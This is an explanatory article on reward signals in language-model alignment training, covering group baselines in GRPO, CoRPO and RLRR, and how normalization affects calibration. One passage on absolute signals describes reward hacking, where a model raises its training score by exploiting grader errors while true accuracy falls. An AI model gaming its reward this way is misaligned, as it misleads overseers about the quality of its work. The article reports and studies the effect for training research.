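# Relative and absolute success criteria in AI alignment training

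## Two kinds of success signal: correct, or better than a comparison

After a language model has learned to predict text, alignment training aims to make its answers correct, helpful and safe. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A score is an *absolute signal* if it depends only on the answer and a fixed standard, such as a match with a known solution. It is a *relative signal* if it depends on how the answer compares with something else, its *comparison point*, which may be another answer, the model's own average or an opponent.

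Suppose a model makes four attempts to find the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. The correct answer is 72 km/h, and all four attempts are wrong. A marker scores each attempt out of ten, with some credit for method.

| Answer | Error | Right (1) or wrong (0) | Marks | Marks minus the average of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 km/h | multiplied instead of dividing | 0 | 1 | −1 |
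| 177.5 km/h | subtracted | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 60 km/h | rounded the time up to 3 hours | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 75 km/h | right division, arithmetic slip | 0 | 4 | +2 |

The zeros and the marks are both absolute, since neither would change if the other three answers were different. The scores in the last column are relative. Training on the zeros favors none of the four answers, while training on the last column makes "75 km/h" more likely, even though it is also wrong. If the other three answers had been correct and earned 10 each, the average would have been 8.5 and "75 km/h" would have scored −4.5.

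When rewards come in grades, training reinforces a failed answer that is merely less bad than its group. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a defect. It happens most often early in training and on hard tasks, where most answers fail. Other developers want the effect. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) trains a model to turn planning problems into formulations a solver can run, and grades failures by severity so that a group of wrong answers still pushes the model towards formulations that at least execute. With plain right-or-wrong rewards, the model would learn nothing from such a group. These groups are common. With 16 answers per question, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) counted nearly 45% of groups as entirely wrong early in training and about 35% at the end. Whether it helps to reward the least bad answer depends on whether that answer is a step towards a right one, as dividing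 distance by time probably is and a more fluent defence of a false claim probably is not.

### How a score changes a model

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the model is treated as a *policy*, a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. The *reward* is the number assigned to an answer. Sometimes a program can check whether an answer is correct, either by comparing the final answer with a reference or by running tests on code. Such a program is called a *verifier*, and training with one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where no verifier exists, the reward comes from a *judge*, which is either a person or a model standing in for one.

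The *policy gradient* is the rule that turns rewards into changes to the model's parameters. The trainer samples answers from the policy and computes the small parameter change that would make each answer more likely. It then weights each change by the answer's reward and applies the sum. This raises the probability of answers with large positive rewards and lowers that of answers with negative rewards. Because the probabilities add up to one, an answer can become more likely only if others become less likely.

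Trainers usually subtract a *baseline* from the reward before the update, and the remainder is the *advantage*. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard method for verifiable tasks, uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as its baseline, much as the last column of the table does. Verma (2026) stresses in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that this kind of training reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt it never makes. If "72 km/h" never appears among the samples, neither an absolute nor a relative signal can reward it.

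### The comparison points in use

A comparison point is *fixed* if training leaves it alone and *moving* if it changes with the model.

| Comparison point | Typical use | Fixed or moving | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the group | GRPO | Moving | The estimate of the update, if each reward depends only on its own answer |
| Reference model | Penalty for drifting from the starting model | Usually fixed | The goal |
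| Second answer | Human preference data | Fixed in a stored dataset, moving if the current model writes both answers | The goal |
| Earlier attempt | Training a model to revise its work | Moving if the model writes both attempts | The goal |
| The model's own majority answer | Training without reference answers | Moving | The goal |
| Opponent | Self-play and debate | Fixed while the opponent is a frozen copy, moving if it trains too | The goal |

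When the comparison point is fixed, a rising score at least means that the model does better against the same thing as before, though a weak comparison point soon stops separating good answers from excellent ones. When the comparison point moves, a rising score no longer means this. A model that plays an exact copy of itself wins half the time by symmetry, however good or bad it is. A moving point can also drift in the wrong direction, as *TRUER* (2026) illustrates with 32 answers to one question. Eighteen share the same error, ten are correct and four contain other errors. If the majority answer counts as correct, only the eighteen are rewarded, so the next batch is likely to contain an even larger wrong majority.

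### Comparison in the estimate and comparison in the goal

The last column of that table shows the most important distinction. Some methods use the comparison only to *estimate the update*, so the best possible policy is the same as it would be without any comparison. In other methods, the comparison *defines the goal*, and "best" means beating the comparison point.

Subtracting the group mean still gives a signal of the first kind, because it shifts every answer's score by the same amount. In the train example, a correct answer earns 10 marks and "75 km/h" earns 4. Their advantages are 8 and 2 if the group average is 2, and 1.5 and −4.5 if it is 8.5. The gap is 6 in both cases, so the best policy is to answer 72 whatever the average. A bad batch does push the model towards "75 km/h", but this comes from the partial credit, and the push reverses once correct answers start to appear.

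*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states that subtracting the group mean leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged if an answer's reward depends on that answer alone. If the reward also depends on the other answers, as with a bonus for being different, the subtraction turns the objective into a zero-sum contest among the answers. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) adds a narrower qualification. Groups that are all right or all wrong produce no update, and in mixed groups the mean tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The update for correct answers to hard questions is therefore too small, though still in the right direction.

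In an invented example of the second kind, a judge compares the model's answer with a stored answer, and the reward is the probability that the judge prefers the model's. The possible answers are C, which is correct, and V and W, which are wrong. When the stored answer is V, the judge prefers C 80% of the time and W 90% of the time, perhaps because W is more polished, so the best policy is to always give W. When the stored answer is C, W wins only 30% of the time and C ties with itself at 50%, so the best policy is to give C. Changing only the stored answer therefore changes the best policy from giving a wrong answer to giving the correct one.

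A judge who always preferred the correct answer would remove the problem, because a wrong answer could then never do better than a right one, whatever the opponent. Relative goals lead to correct answers to the extent that the correct answer is the one that wins.

An objective that includes a reference model can combine absolute and relative criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the usual objective as expected reward minus a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), the reference model stays fixed throughout training. The reward may be absolute, but the best policy also depends on the reference model, because it balances earning reward against staying close to that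 model.

### Why developers use comparisons

Two annotators who disagree over whether a summary deserves a six or an eight can still agree on which of two summaries is better. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing answers is also much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) found that raw scores from automatic judges also vary so much that they destabilize training, and that ranking the answers within each group gave steadier updates and better results.

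Subtraction also removes noise. If answers to an easy question earn about 9 and answers to a hard one about 2, the raw rewards mostly reflect which question came up. Subtracting each question's average leaves the differences between answers, which the model can learn from. For many tasks, nobody can write a verifier, since no program can decide whether a letter of condolence is kind. Experiments in *VLM-AR3L* (2026), where models that interpret images supplied the rewards, suggest that absolute rewards tend to work where overall progress is clearly defined, relative rewards tend to work better in ambiguous situations, and a combination tends to work best.

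Comparisons have no fixed zero point, so they can't show whether an answer is good or only better than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for turning choices into scores, adding five points to every answer's reward doesn't change any predicted choice. Liu and colleagues use an example in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator prefers the second. If the second model had answered Thabo Mbeki, both answers would have been wrong, but the annotator might still have picked one, and the dataset would have recorded a winner in the same way.

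Absolute signals have a zero, but it is only as reliable as the grader. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while true accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This pattern is called *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in how the grader assigns it, while the intended quality stalls or falls. Even rigorous checking misses some problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, set ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to work on open conjectures in geometric analysis and had its proofs checked by computer. Two of its answers were correct for the questions as written, but depended on the questions having left out some conditions. In one, the wording allowed a parameter to equal zero, which made the equation trivial. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring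 short-form factuality in large language models*, estimated an error rate of around 3% in their own carefully built set of factual questions.

### Calibration, and two ways to be confidently wrong

A wrong answer does less harm when it comes with a warning. *Calibration* is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right: of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

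ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

Zero is perfect. The conjecture study gives a worked case. Before each attempt the model stated its chance of success, and 87 problems remained after the researchers removed flawed or already solved ones. In the lowest bin, 42 problems had an average forecast of 0.525 and the model solved 4.8% of them, a gap of 0.477. The other four bins held 19, 17, 8 and 1 problems, with gaps of 0.568, 0.548, 0.450 and 0.900. So

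ECE = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) ÷ 87 ≈ 0.513.

The model forecast a 61.7% success rate overall but solved only 9 of 87 problems (10.3%). This gap is probably larger than it would be on a random set of problems, because the model chose the problems itself, keeping those it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. Its forecasts were still informative. When a problem it solved was paired with one it failed, the solved problem had the higher forecast about 71% of the time.

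Good calibration does not require knowledge. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% is perfectly calibrated. Yet when *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions, five did worse than that guesser on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score.

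"Confidently wrong" has two measurable senses. In the first, the model *states* a high probability for a false answer. If it answers 20 questions at 95% confidence each and gets 12 right, eight answers are confidently wrong, where a calibrated model would have about one. *MSQA* (2026) found that on questions about unfamiliar cultures, most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the June 2026 models were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points, but that average confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the July leaders.

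In the second sense, the model doesn't state a number. It answers the same question many times, and its confidence is the share of the most common answer. If 45 of 50 samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia and five name Canberra, the model is wrong with 90% agreement. One such error is little evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated model would be wrong on a tenth of the questions where it reaches 90%. The model is overconfident if it is wrong more often than that. Repeated sampling also doesn't reliably expose errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three extra answers for each question in a trivia test, and all three repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

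A model can be roughly calibrated by one measure and overconfident by another. In 2024, Wei and colleagues measured confidence in two ways, by the percentage a model stated and by how often it gave the same answer when asked a question 100 times. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy, but the stated percentages were too high.

Training affects the second sense as well as the first. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question from models before and after alignment training. Measured by agreement among those answers, models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning, while many of the further-trained models were overconfident. In one family, the version trained on preference pairs was much worse calibrated than either the original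 or a version trained only to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards, which are an absolute signal, also tends to worsen calibration, according to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026).

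## Advantage baselines: scoring an answer against the group average

Subtracting the group average changes the goal of training less than any other comparison in this field. A short proof shows why, and it is also relevant to the disputed claim in several recent papers that scoring against the group average rewards failure.

### Why a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to a prompt, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training tries to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(y) r(y). The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

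∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the policy, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling. Now subtract a number b from every reward. The average changes by

−b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = −b Σ ∇π(y) = −b ∇(Σ π(y)) = −b ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one and so their gradients add up to zero. This holds as long as b does not depend on which answer was sampled, though it may depend on the prompt or on other answers sampled independently. The result goes back to Ronald Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm.

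Subtracting a baseline b from each reward can reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a model gives answers A and B half the time each, with rewards of 10 and 9, and a single parameter sets the odds of A against B. The derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With no baseline, a sampled A moves the parameter by +5 and a sampled B moves it by −4.5. The average is +0.25, which correctly favors A, but it would take about 360 samples for the noise to shrink to the size of that average. With b = 9.5, A moves the parameter by 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 and B moves it by −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25, so every sample gives the exact average update.

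A baseline may do more than reduce noise. Garg and colleagues cite 2022 work by Mei and colleagues on a related algorithm, where the variance can stay unbounded with or without a baseline. On that account, the baseline mainly controls how aggressive each update is.

### The baselines of PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice before GRPO, trains a second network called a critic. The critic predicts the reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and GRPO do without a critic and sample G answers to the same prompt instead. In their simplest forms, the three advantages are:

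- PPO, for the token at position t: A = r − critic's prediction before that token
- RLOO, for answer i: A = rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards
- GRPO, for answer i: A = (rᵢ − mean of all G rewards) ÷ standard deviation of all G rewards

The division in GRPO has effects of its own, which the next section covers, and the examples here leave it out.

PPO's and RLOO's baselines meet the condition in the proof. GRPO's does not quite, because the mean of all G rewards includes the reward of the answer being scored. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows that this only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G. If one of four answers is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives advantages of 1 and −1/3, while GRPO, before dividing by the standard deviation, gives three quarters of those values, 0.75 and −0.25. With eight answers the factor is 7/8, which has the same effect as a slightly lower learning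 rate.

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the GRPO update is a U-statistic, here an average over all pairs of answers in the group. Each pair moves the model from the worse answer towards the better one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. So GRPO consists entirely of comparisons, but their average is the gradient of an absolute goal. This works because the gaps come from absolute rewards, so they add up. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 1, then A beats C by 3. A judge's preferences need not add up this way.

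Zhou and colleagues also prove that, with enough samples, GRPO does as well as an algorithm with a perfect critic. If the total number of answers is fixed, sampling a larger group for each prompt gives a better baseline but leaves room for fewer prompts. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) splits the error of the update into three variance components and solves for the best group size. According to Zhou and colleagues, that size depends on the training data and the model architecture, but not on the training budget.

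The choice of baseline matters less in practice than the amount of theory about it suggests. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.5% with PPO, 53.9% with REINFORCE using no baseline, and 56.3% with GRPO.

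### How a wrong answer can gain first

The group average seems a more questionable baseline when rewards are graded. In a simplified example, a prompt has three possible answers, each with its own logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

| | Right | Less wrong | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Reward | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Advantage | 2.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
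| Expected push (probability × advantage) | +0.12 | +0.18 | −0.30 |

The mean reward is 0.05 − 0.45 − 1.00 = −1.4, so the less wrong answer has a positive advantage. Overall, training reinforces it more than the right answer because the model gives it nine times as often.

The less wrong answer would rise even without a baseline, because the worse one falls so fast. Suppose the trainer uses b = 0, so that the two wrong answers have advantages of −1 and −2. The direct pushes are then +0.05, −0.45 and −1.00, which add up to −1.4. But the probabilities must still sum to one, so pushing down some answers lifts the rest. In the logit updates, this adds back 1.4, split among the three answers in proportion to their probabilities, as +0.07, +0.63 and +0.70. The totals are +0.12, +0.18 and −0.30, the same as before and the same as with any other constant baseline.

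The best policy is still to give the right answer every time. The less wrong answer has a positive advantage only while the mean reward is below −1, and the mean climbs as the worse answer disappears. It passes −1 once the worse answer is less than twice as likely as the right one. Applying the expected update repeatedly, with a step size of 1, gives this course:

| Steps | Right | Less wrong | Worse | Mean reward |
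|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 45% | 50% | −1.40 |
| 5 | 11% | 74% | 15% | −0.94 |
| 8 | 26% | 63% | 11% | −0.59 |
| 10 | 61% | 31% | 7% | 0.16 |
| 15 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 0.87 |

If training stopped after five steps, the average reward would be higher than at the start, but the model would give the same wrong answer 74% of the time.

Real training samples groups instead of applying the expected update. With eight answers per group, 66% of groups (0.95⁸) would contain no right answer at the start. If such a group has four less wrong answers and four worse ones, the mean is −1.5, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and the right answer's logit doesn't move. Groups that contain the right answer make up for this. With one right answer, three less wrong and four worse, the advantages are +2.25, +0.25 and −0.75. Over many groups, the average update is still the one in the first table, apart from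 the factor of 7/8.

That guarantee helps little in practice if the right answer is rare enough. At a probability of 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight would contain it. The model would learn to avoid the worse answer until nearly every group consisted of eight copies of the less wrong one, and the updates would almost stop. The right answer would still be the optimum, but the model would hardly ever sample it and so could hardly ever learn from it.

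### CoRPO: no reward for failure

Garg and colleagues argue that where a task has an objective notion of correctness, a failed answer should never have a positive advantage, however badly the rest of the group did. They also object that a mean of 4 to 16 samples falls below the model's true expected reward about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. Their method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), which they proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026, changes one line of GRPO:

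baseline = max(correctness threshold, group mean)

As long as the group mean is below the threshold, CoRPO uses the threshold as the baseline, so every failed answer has a negative advantage. Once the mean rises above the threshold, CoRPO is the same as GRPO, and a correct answer that scores below the mean has a negative advantage too.

For the experiments, Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to check solutions. Each example had a question and two candidate solutions, one right and one wrong. The model rated both on a scale of −2 (surely wrong), −1, 1 and 2 (surely right), and its reward depended on the right solution's rating minus the wrong one's:

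| Right solution's rating minus wrong one's | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 to −2 | −1 |
| −3 or −4 | −2 |

In one case from the paper, the first solution was right, but the model rated it −1 and the second solution 1. It received a reward of −1 for this verdict. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so GRPO gave the failed verdict an advantage of +0.125. With the threshold at 0, CoRPO would have given it an advantage of −1. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

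In that case, GRPO was reinforcing a hesitant wrong verdict, which the reward scale penalizes half as much as a confident wrong one. Making the hesitant verdict more likely at the expense of a confident error moves the model towards doubt, which is presumably the purpose of such a scale.

Garg and colleagues trained separate models on coding and on math, then tested each model on both. In the table, pass@16 is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of 16 attempts, and mean@16 is its average accuracy over those attempts.

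| Trained on | Tested on | pass@16, GRPO | pass@16, CoRPO | mean@16, GRPO | mean@16, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Math | 88.8 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Math | Coding | 83.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| Coding | Coding | 87.8 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Math | Math | 89.3 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

CoRPO did slightly better on the subject the model had not trained on, and slightly worse on the one it had. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that CoRPO teaches more general reasoning, but the evidence is thin. The math test had 157 problems, so the gain from 88.8 to 90.1 is about two problems. Pass@16 is also a lenient measure when the task is to choose between two solutions, since a model that guessed at random would pass almost every problem. On mean@16, CoRPO has one gain of 1.5 points, one near-tie and two losses of about the same size as the gain.

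The argument for CoRPO also conflicts with the proof that a constant baseline doesn't change the expected update. On a hard prompt, where the mean of nearly every group is below the threshold, CoRPO's baseline is in effect a constant. With a threshold of 0, the three-answer example is the b = 0 case above. Both wrong answers have negative advantages, but the less wrong one still rises by 0.18, so a negative advantage doesn't necessarily make an answer less likely. The complaint about inflated advantages has a similar weakness. A mean that is too low raises every advantage in its group by the same amount, but the means of other groups are too high, and the errors cancel over many groups.

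CoRPO's baseline depends on the answer being scored on prompts where some group means fall above the threshold and others below it, which slightly changes the expected update. Applying the same maximum to the mean of the *other* answers would remove that change.

CoRPO does make a difference within a single group. Take the group with four less wrong answers and four worse ones, and average the pushes over its eight samples:

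| | Right | Less wrong | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean as baseline | 0 | +0.250 | −0.250 |
| CoRPO, threshold 0 | +0.075 | +0.175 | −0.250 |

Because CoRPO pushes down every answer in the group, some probability moves to answers the model did not sample, which include the right one but also, in a real model, a great many wrong ones. Garg and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Early in training, about 70% of CoRPO's samples used the threshold as their baseline, and positive advantages contributed only 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones, while under GRPO the two contributed roughly equally. CoRPO then raised the probability of correct solutions about evenly, whereas GRPO favored those that were already likely. The better argument for CoRPO is therefore that it keeps the model trying different answers for longer, not that it corrects the goal, since GRPO's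 goal was already to give the right answer.

### Fixed baselines of 0 and 1

The proof implies that if right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the expected gradient is the same whether the model learns only from its successes or only from its failures. With a baseline of b = 0, right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones have 0, so only successes contribute. With b = 1, right answers have an advantage of 0 and wrong ones have −1, so only failures contribute. Suppose a model is right 25% of the time and one parameter sets its log-odds of being right. The expected gradient is 0.25 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.1875 with b = 0 and 0.75 × −0.25 × −1 = 0.1875 with b = 1.

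Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared the two fixed baselines with GRPO on science questions, once with 8 training problems and once with 1,024. In both cases, the fixed baselines gave about the same accuracy on a single attempt as GRPO. They note that Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that learning only from failures worked better, but mostly on math, and when success meant getting at least one of several attempts right.

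In contrast, *From Absolute to Relative* reports that replacing the group mean with a fixed 0.5 significantly lowered accuracy and made long training runs unstable. The two findings are compatible because the proof is about the expected update, for answers freshly sampled from the current model. Rahman and colleagues used only fresh answers. A fixed baseline can also add a lot of noise. If all eight answers to an easy question are right, a baseline of 0.5 reinforces all eight even though none is better than the others, while the group mean produces no update.

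### Groups with no signal

With right-or-wrong rewards, a group produces no update when its answers are all right or all wrong. If the model is right with probability p, this happens in a fraction pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ of groups of size G. For groups of eight, that is 66% of the time when the model is right on 5% or 95% of attempts, and less than 1% of the time when it is right on half. As training makes hard questions easy for the model, a growing share of the computation is wasted. In the runs reported in *From Absolute to Relative*, the share of groups with mixed results fell below 40%.

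The simplest response is to discard uniform groups. The remaining groups show the bias that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* describes. Suppose the model answers a question correctly on 10% of attempts. About 43% of groups of eight will then be all wrong. In the mixed groups, the average score is about 18%, and a correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.79. Measured against the true mean of 10%, its advantage would be 0.90.

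This bias doesn't skew the overall update toward right or wrong answers. Nearly all of the shortfall for right answers comes from including each answer in its own average, which multiplies the advantages of right and wrong answers alike by 7/8. Wrong answers have an average advantage of about −0.17 in mixed groups, which is too harsh, and zero in all-wrong groups, which is too lenient. Over all groups, their average is −0.09, again 7/8 of the true value. The paper states that the group baseline is unbiased before anyone selects the mixed groups.

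The effect of dropping uniform groups depends on how the trainer replaces them. Using a group for a new prompt keeps the expected update in the same direction and makes it larger, since hard questions are kept less often but count for more when they are. By contrast, resampling the same prompt until the results are mixed gives hard questions extra weight, by a factor of about 1.8 for one the model gets right 10% of the time and about 13 for one it gets right 1% of the time. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) deliberately do something similar in *GDEPO* when they train models to write formal proofs. If a group contains no valid proof, they sample again up to a fixed number of rounds, and if a proof then turns up, they take extra training steps on it.

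The remedy in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* also enlarges the advantages of right answers to hard questions, along with those of wrong answers to easy ones. It measures difficulty by comparing each group's score with a running estimate of the model's accuracy. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised GRPO's average on five math benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7. The gain probably comes from the new weighting, since the uncorrected update was already in the right direction on average.

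Xiong and colleagues studied uniform groups by starting with REINFORCE and no baseline. With a reward of −1 for each wrong answer, training on an all-wrong group lowers the probability of every answer in it. Removing these groups gave by far the largest improvement of the variants they tried on Llama-3.2-3B. Removing all-right groups did little, and subtracting the group mean did not help. They conclude that GRPO works mainly because it ignores all-wrong groups. However, subtracting the mean also sets every advantage in an all-wrong group to zero, so that variant's lack of improvement is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

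### Making the rewards more relative

*From Absolute to Relative*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes the opposite course from CoRPO. Its method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), ranks the answers in a group so that even a uniform group has winners and losers. A separate model ranks them by quality, but right answers always come before wrong ones, and among right answers much shorter ones come first. In the main version, the rank adds a small bonus to the right-or-wrong reward:

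reward = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(lowest rank ÷ own rank − 1)

Because tanh levels off at 1, the bonus never exceeds 0.1. For four wrong answers ranked 1 to 4, the bonuses are 0.100, 0.076, 0.032 and 0. Subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.048, +0.024, −0.020 and −0.052. On its own, this would reinforce the two best wrong answers, which is what Garg and colleagues object to. The proof doesn't answer this objection here, because the bonus depends on the other answers in the group and so changes the goal as well as the estimate.

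RLRR guards against this by capping the advantage of a wrong answer at +0.001 and keeping that of a right answer at or above −0.001. The four wrong answers end up with +0.001, +0.001, −0.020 and −0.052, so on balance training discourages them. Four right answers with the same ranks would get +0.048, +0.024, −0.001 and −0.001, so on balance training would encourage them. The limits therefore restore the absolute distinction between right and wrong in groups where subtracting the mean had removed it.

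RLRR beat GRPO on math benchmarks by 55.4 to 53.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 65.9 to 62.9 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper's own checks suggest that judging quality accounts for only part of this gain. When answers with the same correctness were ranked at random, the average on four benchmarks was 37.5, compared with 36.3 for GRPO and 38.0 for the full method, so about 70% of the gain required no judgment of quality. Leaving correctness out of the ranking lowered the score by 1.4 points on a set of six benchmarks. With 16 answers per prompt instead of 8, GRPO matched RLRR at 55.4, as one would expect if RLRR mostly makes up for uniform groups, which become rarer as groups grow. RLRR's added pushes are also much weaker than those that Xiong and colleagues found harmful, which may be why they help.

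GDEPO, by Yan and colleagues, goes further than a cap. It addresses the reverse of CoRPO's problem, in which a correct proof can score below its group's average and get a negative advantage because the reward also counts qualities such as brevity. In GDEPO, the proof checker alone decides the sign of the advantage, and the other rewards affect only its size. A negative advantage for a correct proof is harmless in the long run if the proofs that beat it are also correct. But if the brevity bonus is so large that a short wrong proof can outscore a long correct one, the reward favors the wrong proof, and changing the baseline cannot fix that.

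## Dividing by the group's spread, and rewards that depend on the group

The proof about baselines covers only subtraction, and it assumes that each answer's reward depends only on that answer. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards as well, and some developers add rewards for answers that differ from the rest of the group. Either step can change what the model learns.

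### Right-or-wrong rewards: harder questions count for more

Dividing by the group's spread does little harm when rewards are right-or-wrong. Suppose one of eight answers to a hard question is right, and four of eight answers to a medium question are right.

| | Hard: right | Hard: wrong | Medium: right | Medium: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted | +0.88 | −0.13 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Also divided by the standard deviation | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

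Right answers have positive advantages with or without the division. The division mainly changes how much each question counts. With it, the push from wrong answers towards right ones on the hard question is 66% as strong as on the medium question, up from 44% without it.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the effect for large groups. If p is the chance of a right answer to a question, GRPO that divides by the group's spread raises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. On that scale, going from 5% to 10% counts almost twice as much as going from 50% to 55%. The best answer to every question is still the right one, so this weighting matters only when improving on one question makes the model worse at another, or when training stops early.

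The division can even help. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it acts as an adaptive step size, with larger steps on questions where the reward changes smoothly. After 300 steps of training on grade-school math, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 3 percentage points higher with the division on easy questions and 7 points higher on hard ones. There was no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions. A small experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect. After 80 steps, a one-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs that removed both the division and GRPO's adjustment for answer length.

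### Why the division makes forecasts overconfident

The division is more harmful when the model has to state a probability for an uncertain event. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied this case with a log-likelihood reward. For a stated probability x, the reward is ln x if the event happens and ln(1 − x) if it doesn't. This is an absolute signal, and its expected value is highest when x is the true probability.

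Suppose the true probability of an event is 70%, and half the forecasts in a group are 70% and half are 90%. The event happens only once, so the trainer scores the whole group against the same outcome.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| Advantage of 90%, mean subtracted | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.077 |
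| Advantage of 90%, also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.400 |

Forecasting 90% gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it doesn't. Subtracting the mean preserves this difference, so the 90% forecast correctly has a negative expected advantage. But the standard deviation of the group's rewards is 0.126 when the event happens and 0.549 when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the small gain and the large loss into +1 and −1. This removes the extra penalty for being badly wrong, so the more extreme forecast is favored whenever the event is more likely than not.

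Bereket and Leskovec give the general formulas. Let p be the true probability, r(x, 1) and r(x, 0) the rewards for forecast x when the event does and doesn't happen, μ₁ and μ₀ the model's average rewards in those two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the typical standard deviations within a group. The expected advantages are:

- true advantage: A(x) = p [r(x, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p) [r(x, 0) − μ₀]
- GRPO without the division: (1 − 1/G) × A(x)
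- GRPO with the division: approximately (p/σ₁) [r(x, 1) − μ₁] + ((1 − p)/σ₀) [r(x, 0) − μ₀]

The last formula has the same form as the true advantage, but with weights p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀ in place of p and 1 − p. The model therefore learns as if the odds of the event were p/σ₁ to (1 − p)/σ₀.

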